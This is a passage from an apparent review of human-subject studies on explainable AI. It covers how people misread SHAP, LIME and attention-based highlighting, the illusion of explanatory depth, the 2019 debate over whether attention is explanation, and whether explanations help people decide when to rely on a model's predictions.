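The explanations raised the online group's perceived understanding by only 0.42 points. These participants already rated themselves above the middle of the scale after a few minutes of looking at predictions alone, so most of their confidence did not come from the Shapley values. Some of the rise may reflect the extra time they spent with the model. The study could not rule this out because it had no group that spent the same time without explanations.

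Writing an explanation of 50 to 100 words led almost half of the moderated group to lower their rating by at least one level. It barely affected the online group, who spent about seven minutes writing, compared with eleven for the moderated group. Two-thirds of the online group lowered their rating at the end, when they saw how they had done, and the group's average finished below where it had started.

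The test had eight questions. Six used forward simulation, in which participants predicted the model's output for a new case, here by choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 81–100%. In the other two, they picked which of three borrowers the model would rate as most or least risky. The moderated group got 2.85 questions right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Participants' wrong answers were also closer to the correct range, missing it by an average of 1.07 ranges in the moderated group and 1.22 online, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

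So people learned something, but only enough to answer about one more question in eight correctly. Even that gain may not be due to the explanations. Everyone who took the test had seen the shaded table, so the study cannot separate the effect of the shading from what people learned from the predictions alone or already believed about risky borrowers.

The test was also hard to pass using local explanations. Someone could read every shaded cell correctly and still fail, because a value's effect in one row may not carry over to the next. Six participants in the moderated group thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest that they struggled with these changing effects. One decided that credit history went with the prediction regardless of the other features, then loaded more cases and found an exception. Some settled on rules such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk"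 and overlooked the influence of another feature, such as gender. Some assumed that a feature's effect always went in one direction, so that more dependants would always mean more risk or always less, and called the model illogical when they found exceptions. All six realised that the features interacted, but they often misjudged how much.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Chromik and colleagues attribute the falling self-ratings to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* uses the example of a toilet, which many people are surprised to find they can't explain.

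The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, in experiments described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One proposed reason is that people find it hard to say what a complete explanation of a mechanism would contain. They may therefore never notice the gaps in their understanding of a zip, though they would notice at once if they couldn't name a country's capital.

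Another proposed reason is that people who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. This applies directly to SHAP, because a table of Shapley values lists every feature with a number but doesn't show how the features interact. Chromik and colleagues also suspect that people turn what they remember of a few cases into rules, and notice the inconsistencies only when they have to state those rules.

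The evidence that SHAP users suffer from this illusion may have another explanation. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Self-ratings may therefore have dropped after the writing task because people lost confidence in general, not because they discovered a particular gap in their knowledge of the model. The final drop followed feedback on the model itself, but hearing that they got three questions out of eight right would lower most people's self-ratings, whatever caused the mistakes.

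The rating scale also doesn't match the test. People who rated themselves 4 or 5 claimed little more than a grasp of which features matter most, while the prediction questions required something closer to level 7, so a person could deserve a 4 and still do badly. But participants evidently expected to do better than they did, especially online, where even people with five correct answers tended to lower their ratings. The study is good evidence that people did not know how well they could predict the model, but weaker evidence that the Shapley values misled them.

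In an audit of 3,735 interactions between people and an AI system, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that Shapley-based explanations consistently made analysts more confident without improving their performance. The study measured how well people did their work, not how well they understood the model.

### Bar charts against SHAP's specialised plots

Chromik and colleagues designed their own display, so their results don't show how well people read the standard ones. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared a plain bar chart with a force plot and a waterfall plot. A waterfall plot starts each bar where the last one ended. For the loan applicant, one bar would run from 35% to 55% and the next from 55% to 80%. Both the force plot and the waterfall plot are meant to make clear that the scores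 add up to the prediction, which isn't clear from a row of separate bars.

The first experiment had 267 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and used a model that predicts house prices in Boston from 12 features. Each participant saw two of the three plot types, one for each of two houses, and answered nine questions about each plot. Two questions asked which features mattered most, four asked whether features raised or lowered the price, and three required combining the effects of several features. The percentages below are for a typical participant, converted from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

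| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Whether features raise or lower the price | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| What features do in combination | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Participants did worse with the force plot than with the bar chart on the easiest questions, and they found it less informative. They clearly did worse when they saw the force plot first, but not when they had already used another plot, which suggests that the force plot is readable but unfamiliar. Participants did no better overall with the waterfall plot than with the bar chart, even on questions about combined effects, which the waterfall plot should have made easier. It gave them a small advantage on the harder questions only when they saw it second.

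Collaris and colleagues then tried to fix the designs. They flipped the waterfall plot so that it read from top to bottom, and moved the features that raise the price to the right-hand side of the force plot, where most charts put positive numbers. A second experiment with 279 new participants showed no notable improvement. The researchers tentatively recommend bar charts, since the alternatives are more complicated and give readers no measurable benefit.

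Knowing about AI didn't help either. Across both experiments, people who reported more knowledge of AI found the plots slightly more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. The effect was small, and the participants came from an ordinary crowdsourcing site, so the result is weak evidence about professional engineers, though data scientists misread these plots too. It is still evidence against the idea that ordinary readers misread the plots because they lack general familiarity with AI.

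People who found a plot more informative also tended to score higher. This can be consistent with the results of Chromik and colleagues, because a group can be overconfident as a whole even if its more confident members do better.

### Conclusions that the bars don't support

The low scores in the middle row of the table owe a good deal to one question, which asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The options were that the price would rise, fall or stay the same, or that "You cannot tell". The last was correct, because a SHAP score compares the house with the average and does not show what a change would do. Yet 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. This is the first misreading from the loan example, and nearly everyone made it. (Leaving this question out, along with another that had confusing wording, did not alter the comparison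 between the plots.)

Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants relied on common sense, such as the assumption that house prices fall when crime rises. People who reasoned this way may have been right about the model, but they were using what they knew about houses. The same habit would mislead them about a model that had learned something odd, and checking for odd behaviour is one of the main reasons to look at an explanation.

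Reading a SHAP score as the effect of a small change in a feature is an understandable mistake, because that reading is roughly correct for LIME, whose multipliers approximate how the prediction responds to such a change. Developers commonly draw LIME and SHAP scores as the same sort of bar chart, with bars to the left and right of a central line, so readers can't tell from the bars which interpretation is correct.

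Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this habit of reading too much into an explanation. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw four types of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease:

- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
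- a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual explanation
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree

The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was accurate, so any misunderstanding had to come from the reading.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed, such as that the model uses all seven features and that glucose is the most important. The other could not be inferred from the explanation. For one of the bar charts, the second statement was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. The bars showed only how important each feature was, not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

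Participants judged the first kind of statement correctly 68% of the time for the bar chart, 85% for the map, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They were much worse at recognising what an explanation left open. They did best with the counterfactual, at 39% correct. The study's regression results imply about 20% for the bar chart, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so participants were systematically filling in what the bars left out.

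When the bar chart didn't give enough information to judge a statement, participants who answered wrongly reported more confidence than those who correctly said it was impossible to infer. For statements that the chart did give enough information to judge, participants who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. Participants also rated the bar chart and the map as easier to understand than the other two explanations. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the ones they are most likely to over-interpret.

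The evidence for that ranking is weak. The study compared four explanation types using a different pair of statements for each, so the statement about the bar chart may have been more tempting, since most people already believe that a high body mass index is bad for them. Participants may also have been reluctant to answer that something can't be inferred. That was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but they chose it fewer than two times on average. The bar chart was also global, so the study does not test SHAP's local scores. The study is more convincing on the narrower point that a reader can understand what a chart shows, believe something it does not show, and be unable to tell the two apart.

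Participants with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics were better at judging what the explanations conveyed, with 2.74 correct answers out of four against 2.46 for the others. But they had no statistically significant advantage at recognising what the explanations left open.

### LIME and SHAP in the hands of data scientists

If common sense is responsible for many of these errors, hiding the names of the features should remove them. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) labelled the features F1 to F5, after people in a trial run relied on what they knew about matters such as crime rates instead of reading the explanation. All 46 participants had experience of machine learning or data science, so the study did not test non-experts, although 34 were new to explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP.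 The results therefore show which difficulties remain when neither common sense nor a lack of training can be the cause.

A model sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. Twenty-four participants saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations. Participants studied explanations for three homes, then answered questions about how the features would affect the prediction for a new one. Right answers earned two points and wrong answers lost one. SHAP users averaged 13.73 points and LIME users 11.42, a difference that was not statistically significant. The SHAP users' average fell from 8.18 points for a home that the model classified with confidence to 5.55 for one closer to the boundary between two classes. A rejected applicant close to the threshold is in a similar position, and probably has the most reason to study the chart.

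In another task, participants had to predict the model's output for homes it had misclassified. SHAP users were right in 15 of 44 answers and LIME users in 20 of 48, while random guessing among the three classes would be right a third of the time. Many SHAP users correctly named the home's real price class but not the class the model predicted. After participants had seen explanations of more cases, including some that the model got wrong, the figures rose to 23 of 44 and 31 of 48. But they were answering the same questions about the same homes a second time, so part of the improvement may be due to practice.

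The interviews revealed two faults in the displays. SHAP's plots stretched the bars to fill the available space, so a feature with a tiny effect could get a long bar. An applicant with scores of +1 and +2 would see the same picture as one with +20 and +40, apart from the small numbers on the axis. Eight SHAP users said the changing scale had misled them. LIME's labels puzzled people because the ranges changed without explanation. For example, a label might describe F1 as "between 0.26 and 0.36" for one home and "below 0.26" for another in the same price class.

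These participants also judged their own understanding poorly. The researchers asked 20 of them which of the first two homes had been harder, and 15 chose the first, often because they felt they had got used to the charts by the second. None of those 15 had answered the questions about the second home correctly.

### Complexity and apparent simplicity

Complexity is a good explanation for readers' trouble with force plots, shifting scales and LIME's changing ranges. Readers did better with a plainer chart or after some practice, and a developer could fix the faults in the displays without changing the content of the explanation. Complexity probably also explains why only about half of the answers about combined effects were right. None of these studies directly tested whether people know that scores are measured from an average, but the questions about combined effects come closest.

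Chart difficulty does not explain why people treat a score as the effect of a change. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people made a closely related mistake with a simple set of bars that they found easy to understand, and they were confident in their answers. A bar labelled "low income +20" looks complete, so the reader has no reason to ask what it leaves out. Making the chart plainer would remove any clues that something is missing.

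People misread a local score as a general rule both because the model is complicated and because the score hides this. The effect of one feature depends on the others, but the score reduces each effect to one number. With the loan model, a bank could avoid the problem by printing the table of four predictions. The model that Chromik and colleagues used had only seven features, each with two to four possible values, but the equivalent table would have 384 entries, so any explanation short enough to read has to leave most of them out.

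Developers could warn readers about what an explanation leaves out. Xuan and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because the list of omissions is too long to print and readers might not know how to apply it. They suggest combining explanations that cover each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual explanation and a feature-importance chart, but they did not test whether people who see both make fewer mistakes.

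## Do attention weights and highlighted words explain a model's answer to its readers?

Unlike a SHAP plot, a text with shaded words looks like something people can read without training, because anyone can see which words are darkest and conclude that they decided the answer. That conclusion is safe only if the shading is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computed, and if readers interpret it correctly. Either condition can fail without the other. Researchers can test faithfulness without readers, and they can test how people interpret highlighted words without a model.

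### Why a weight is not a contribution

The head multiplies the attention weights given earlier for "payment arrived late" by the tokens' value vectors. In this example, each value vector is a single number.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| payment | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 12% |
| arrived | 0.24 | 2 | 0.48 | 88% |
| late | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

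Shading the words by attention weight would make "payment" by far the darkest, although "arrived" contributes most of the output. If the value for "payment" were −0.1, the darkest word would even lower the output, to 0.48 − 0.067 = 0.413.

Real value vectors contain many numbers, so they differ in direction as well as in size. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, proposed a measure that takes account of both:

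contribution of a token = attention weight × (length of its value vector / length of the output vector) × cosine of the angle between the two vectors

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A token with a large weight can therefore contribute nothing, or a negative amount. The tokens' contributions add up to 1, like the shares in the table.

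In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in these contributions. Much of the mismatch came from the first token of the text, which many heads weight heavily although it contributes little. Without that token, attention weights explained 45% of the variance, and attention weights combined with direction explained 83%.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also tested which measure best identifies the tokens that matter to a model's predictions. They ranked the tokens by each measure, zeroed the value vectors of the top or bottom tokens, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. If a ranking is good, zeroing the top tokens hurts prediction much more than zeroing the bottom ones. Of the four rankings they compared, the contribution measure's was the best and raw attention's was the worst in all four language models. But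 the contribution measure covers only what happens inside an attention layer, so it doesn't trace a word's influence through the later layers to the answer.

### The 2019 dispute

The best-known argument about attention as explanation is older than today's language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention step near the end. These networks read a text word by word and carry information forward. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

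"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with how much deleting a word changed the prediction, and with the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word's input. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, attention on film reviews averaged about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.3 with deletion. The gradient and deletion usually agreed with each other more closely than either did with attention.

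Agreement between attention and the gradient on the same reviews rose to about 0.65 in a simpler model that handled each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network lowered agreement because its representation of each word already contains information about other words when it computes attention. A heavy weight at the position of "waste" may therefore reflect the rest of the sentence. The same mixing happens in a transformer after its first layer.

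Jain and Wallace then changed the weights of trained models. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. But when a model predicted diabetes from hospital notes, a few words indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

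Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with other measures but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had invented new weights for one text at a time without changing the rest of the model, so they had not found a model that would produce those weights by itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second explanation doesn't make the first false.

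They proposed four tests of their own, again on recurrent networks:

- **Equal weights.** They gave every word the same weight. On two news-sorting tasks the model did almost as well as before, so those tasks cannot show whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes task, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Retraining.** They trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied a good deal, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.
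- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the original weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905, compared with 0.863 when all words counted equally, so the weights do contain information about which words matter.
- **A rival model.** They trained a complete model to make the same predictions with different attention. It succeeded, although its weights usually differed less from the originals than those found by Jain and Wallace. When the simple model borrowed the rival's weights for film reviews, its score fell to 0.700.

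The last two results are the best evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary. But the rival model also shows that two models can make nearly the same predictions while highlighting different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. Much of the remaining disagreement was about what "explanation" means. If it means a plausible account, one that makes sense to a person, researchers can only judge it by asking people, and neither team did.

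### Attention in newer models

Both papers used small networks with one attention step, so their results don't transfer directly to models with hundreds of heads. More recent work has mostly addressed the narrower question of whether attention weights predict the effects of changing the input or the model.

Raw attention weights often don't explain a model's answer to its readers. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, made four small language models attend more to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of", tokens that seemed to help the models use earlier text. Attention to those tokens rose by 16–24% where the researchers measured it. Two models did no better, one showed tentative signs of doing worse, and the fourth had mixed results that roughly cancelled out. But the researchers applied the same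 boost to every head in every layer, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether particular heads matter.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) describes a sharper mismatch between attention and causal effect in a transformer trained on number theory. Its inputs are numbers at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the researchers altered the model's internal values, position 31 had the largest effect on the output, yet it received less than 1% of the attention in the head they examined. Position 11 was one of the two positions with the most attention but was not in the top ten by causal effect. Attention was still a rough guide, because it correctly highlighted the prime-numbered positions as a group.

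The most favourable evidence comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They measured the influence of each part of a source text on a language model's response by how much the probability of that response dropped when they removed the part. Attention averaged over all heads was an unreliable predictor of influence. They therefore removed random pieces of text from a set of training examples, measured the effects, and used these to learn how much weight to give each head. For a new text, the weighted sum of the heads' attention then predicted influence about as well as methods that repeat the removals every time, with much less computation.

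One of their examples shows why averaging across attention heads fails. The model was given a report of an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head concentrated on the three distances in the report, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two others put their weight on passages that seemed unrelated to the question. Averaging all the heads dilutes the useful head's focus on the distances.

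The survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) also describes pictures of raw attention as unreliable causal explanations. Another survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), lists attention rollout and relevance propagation as the methods that have become standard instead. Attention rollout multiplies the attention maps of successive layers to follow information through the model. It still uses only the attention weights, so it would make the same mistake about "payment" and "arrived". Relevance propagation distributes the model's final score backwards through the whole network, including the steps that attention maps leave out.

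The dispute is therefore narrower than the titles of the 2019 papers suggest. Attention weights can be part of a faithful explanation if someone has checked them against the effects of removing text. Non-experts are most likely to see text shaded by raw weights averaged over heads, and those weights have not passed that check.

### Medical experts rate the highlighting

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested attention-based highlighting on people who have a use for it. Physicians who rely on published research need to know whether an article is a systematic review, a randomised trial or something else. The researchers trained a transformer to sort medical articles by type, which it did very accurately, with an average F1 score of 0.97. They averaged the attention weights from its final layer over the heads and used the results to highlight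 words in each abstract.

Five medical experts each labelled 200 articles. They saw the abstracts as plain text or with attention shown as background colour, as the brightness of the text, or as a bar under each word. After each article, they rated how helpful the highlighted words and the model's stated probability had each been, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The experts did not find the highlighting very helpful. For systematic reviews, they rated it 2.58 on average with background colour and 1.75 with bars. For randomised trials, the averages were 2.34 with text brightness and 1.62 with bars. They rated the model's probability above 4 on average for every type of article, however the words were displayed. A likely reason is that a probability helps the expert decide whether to check the label, while someone who can recognise a randomised trial from its abstract may not need help finding the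 important words.

The low scores for bars surprised the researchers, because people generally judge lengths more accurately than shades of colour. Bars also caused the most frustration, scoring 49 out of 100 on a workload questionnaire, compared with 30 for background colour and 28 for plain text. These scores varied widely among the five experts, who already knew the plain version from their normal work.

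Five people are too few to say much about physicians in general, and these were domain experts, so the study does not show how a patient would interpret the same display. The ratings also measure perceptions, so an expert could dislike the highlighting but work faster with it, or like it but mislabel more articles. We can't tell from the ratings whether the problem was the averaged weights or a display of information that nobody was looking for. They do show that the way weights are displayed affects how helpful people think an explanation is, since the bars and the background colours came from the same model's weights.

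### How lay users read shaded words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, removed faithfulness as a factor by shading words at random. They gave 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with the red shading presented as a measure of each word's importance to an AI system that judges whether a review is positive or negative. For one word in each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it had been to the system.

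The shade had by far the largest effect on participants' ratings, but several irrelevant things also affected the ratings, so people weren't simply reading the shading. The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 people and importance scores from a real model.

| Factor | Effect on ratings in the first study | Significant in the German study? | Significant with real scores? |
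|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Rose up to about eight letters, then fell | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Fell as sentences got longer | Yes | No |
| Place in the session | Rose over the 150 sentences | Yes | No |
| Emotional tone of the word | Rose for strongly positive or negative words | Not tested | No |
| Rank of the shade in its sentence | Rose if other words were paler | No | Yes |

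Ratings rose at first with word length, probably because longer words have larger coloured boxes around them. The effect of emotional tone suggests that people partly answered a different question, namely how important the word would have been to them. One participant gave a full stop a 3, unsure why it would matter, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Another gave "Absolutely" a 3 because they judged its shade of red to be the third darkest of four.

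*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports the same effect of word length for Wikipedia sentences, with SHAP values as the scores. The effect is therefore well established. The experiments show that irrelevant features shift people's ratings, but not how often people are wrong, because there is no correct rating for a given shade of red.

Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections. The first used results from the original study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words paler or darker to compensate. Ratings no longer drifted upwards during the session, although the drift with ordinary shading had not been statistically significant in that study. But the correction replaced the effect of word length with a different distortion. The second drew a bar for each word in a separate area of the same size, which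 removed the effect of word length. Neither correction dealt with most of the other factors, and the bars did not stop people from judging a word by comparison with its neighbours, although the researchers had hoped they would.

Bars removed a bias among lay users, while the medical experts in the study by Carvallo and colleagues rated bars least helpful. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different bars, tasks and readers. But a developer who chose a display by asking people what they found helpful could easily reject the one they read more accurately.

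### Words that predict the unexpected

Even when a highlight is faithful to the model and people read it correctly, it may not help them understand the model's answer. In *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained models to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. They used logistic regression, a type of linear model, so there was no doubt about what the models had learned. Some of the learned associations looked wrong. The word "problems" counted as evidence of a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems". "Fit" counted as evidence of a negative review because people mention whether a product fits mainly when it doesn't. "Minutes" was a positive word in reviews of car products, as in "5 minutes to install", but a negative one in reviews of pet supplies, where it usually described how quickly a product broke.

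Each of the study's 300 participants saw four such words. For each word, they judged whether it suggested a positive or a negative review, described situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and decided whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to the last question was always yes, because the researchers had chosen words that the models needed. One group of 50 saw only the word. The other five groups of 50 also saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, example reviews, a list of common phrases containing it, or a combination of these.

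The table shows which kinds of help produced a statistically significant improvement over seeing the word alone.

| Help provided | Judged the direction correctly | Also accepted the word as strong evidence | Described valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Better | Better | No clear change |
| Example reviews | No clear change | Better | Better |
| Common phrases | Better | No clear change | Better |
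| Reviews and pie chart | Better | Better | No clear change |
| Phrases and pie chart | Better | Better | Better |

Participants who saw only the word judged its direction correctly half the time, no better than chance. Attention highlighting has much the same problem, because it doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the model's answer. A reader who sees "problems" highlighted in a review that the model classified as positive may assume that the word counted as a complaint but was outweighed, when it actually counted towards the positive classification.

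The pie chart quickly helped people give the right answers, but it did not make them better at describing how a reviewer would use the word. They also found the system no more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than the group without help did. Qu and colleagues warn that figures alone may persuade people to accept a model's reasoning without understanding it. Combining the pie chart with reviews or phrases improved both people's answers and their opinion of the system. No form of help made people more confident in their judgements.

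The results show that a single highlighted word can be too little information even when the model is one of the simplest in use. They don't show how common puzzling words are in ordinary explanations, because the researchers picked such words deliberately.

### Readable but unfaithful, or faithful but puzzling

Suppose the film-review model shades "waste" and the reader concludes that this word led to the negative verdict. If the shading is unfaithful, the reader can't tell from the screen. Readers have less reason to doubt highlighted words that look sensible, and a clearer display makes a false explanation more convincing. Expertise in films or medicine doesn't help much, because knowing which words ought to matter doesn't show what the model did. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that looking at attention weights cannot establish what caused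 an output, and that someone has to change part of the model and observe the result. The developer should do this before showing the highlighting to anyone.

When a highlight is faithful but puzzling, readers may lose trust in a model that is right, or invent a reason for the highlighted word. They need more information, such as phrases or examples that show how the word is used. Highlighting a more intuitive word instead would make the explanation easier to accept but unfaithful.

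Sometimes, though, the reader is right to be puzzled, because the highlighted word is poor evidence. LIME revealed that a newsgroup classifier was treating the word "Posting" as evidence of atheism. To a lay user, this looks no odder than treating "problems" as evidence about a product review, which is sound. A pie chart would not help users tell the two apart, because nearly all the training messages containing "Posting" were in the atheism group, which makes the word look like excellent evidence. Reading some of those messages might reveal the mistake, but Qu and colleagues tested only words that remained useful on new reviews, so their study can't show whether people would notice.

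## Do these explanations help people decide when to follow a model?

A reader who notices that a newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting" benefits only if they then distrust the prediction. To test whether explanations help people choose when to follow a model, researchers have measured the decisions people make. On average, people decide barely better with a prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone, though some explanations have made decisions worse and a few have made them much better.

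### Appropriate reliance

People rely on a model appropriately if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Model is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Someone who agrees with a model may not have relied on it at all. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the model's. By this measure, overreliance means switching from a right answer to the model's wrong one.

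Understanding how a model works doesn't guarantee that people will know when to follow it. A loan officer who knows exactly how the model combines income and payment record can work out that it will predict an 80% risk of default, but not whether the applicant will default, since that may depend on facts the model never received. Another officer, who has repeatedly seen the model's forecasts for self-employed applicants turn out wrong, can learn to overrule them without knowing how the model works.

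Overall accuracy is also an imperfect guide, because it can rise when people simply trust the model more. Suppose a loan officer must approve or reject 100 applications, and a model gives the right advice on 80 of them. An officer who always follows the model will get 80 right without ever judging when its advice is wrong.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
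|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Explanation that makes the officer more trusting | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Explanation that helps the officer spot errors | 72 | 10 | 82 |

The explanation in the middle row raises accuracy by 12 points, although the officer catches only two of the model's 20 errors instead of six. The bank would make even more correct decisions, 80 in total, if it always followed the model. The officer improves on the model only in the bottom row.

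### Seeing how a model sets a price

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people catch its mistakes. In their experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the number by which the model multiplied each feature, while others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for almost every apartment. The multipliers were a perfectly faithful explanation, because the model used them to calculate its predictions.

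The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on 10 New York apartments, learning the real price of each, and then assessed 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the multipliers of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so the display improved objective understanding. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On average, participants would have done better to accept the model's predictions than to adjust them.

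The last two apartments had unusual layouts. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 above a similar one with a single bathroom. People who could see the multipliers corrected this inflated prediction less than people who could not, even though the bathroom multiplier was on their screens. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, participants who had no model gave the most accurate estimates, and those who saw the multipliers gave the least accurate.

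The results were much the same when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layouts. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those with the multipliers corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In a fourth experiment, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the multipliers.

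So complexity can do harm even when people can read a display. These participants understood the two-feature model well, but the display seems to have distracted them from the apartment. However, the evidence about mistakes comes from only two apartments, and the researchers invented the one with three bathrooms, so it had no true price.

### A placebo explanation

People may behave differently just because they have a chart to look at, so comparing a chart with no chart doesn't show whether its content helps. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) therefore included a placebo, a bar chart that looked like the real explanations but displayed random scores.

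Their 796 participants, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, judged pairs of models that predict the price of an Airbnb listing. One model in each pair was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the New York model was more accurate. For each of ten pairs, participants saw the two models' predictions and errors for one listing, along with a bar chart of each model's most important features. They then chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings.

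Besides the placebo, the study tested three real explanations. Two showed the multipliers from ridge and lasso regression, linear models that keep the multipliers small. The third showed SHAP scores. Some participants saw models with 19 numerical features, and others saw models with eight more, mostly categories such as the type of room. The table gives the share of correct choices, where guessing would score 50%.

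| What the bars showed | 19 numerical features | With the eight extra features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge multipliers | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso multipliers | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP scores | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

With the 19 numerical features, the real explanations beat the placebo, which showed meaningless bars, by three to six points. With the extra features, people who saw ridge multipliers did 13.5 points worse than people who saw the placebo, and those who saw lasso multipliers did about six points worse. SHAP beat the placebo by about nine points.

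The placebo group's 60.2% looks odd for a chart that contains no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these participants chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, although the instructions warned that this could mislead. That shortcut would have been right for six of the ten pairs with the extra features and five of the ten without them, close to the group's score. Real explanations may have distracted people from this crude but useful clue. Without the placebo group for comparison, a researcher could easily have taken the 54.3% for lasso as a small success.

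Another possible reason for SHAP's good result is that its participants had an easier choice. With the extra features, the New York and Los Angeles models in the SHAP group scored 0.65 and 0.29 for accuracy on the test listings, compared with 0.61 and 0.46 in the ridge group. A larger gap between two models should be easier to spot. With only the 19 numerical features, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so neither was much better than the other.

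The charts showed between one and 19 features, but the number made no detectable difference, so shortening the list would not have fixed the problem, at least for this task. The task also differed from how people ordinarily rely on a model, because participants decided which model deserved more trust, not whether to accept a particular prediction.

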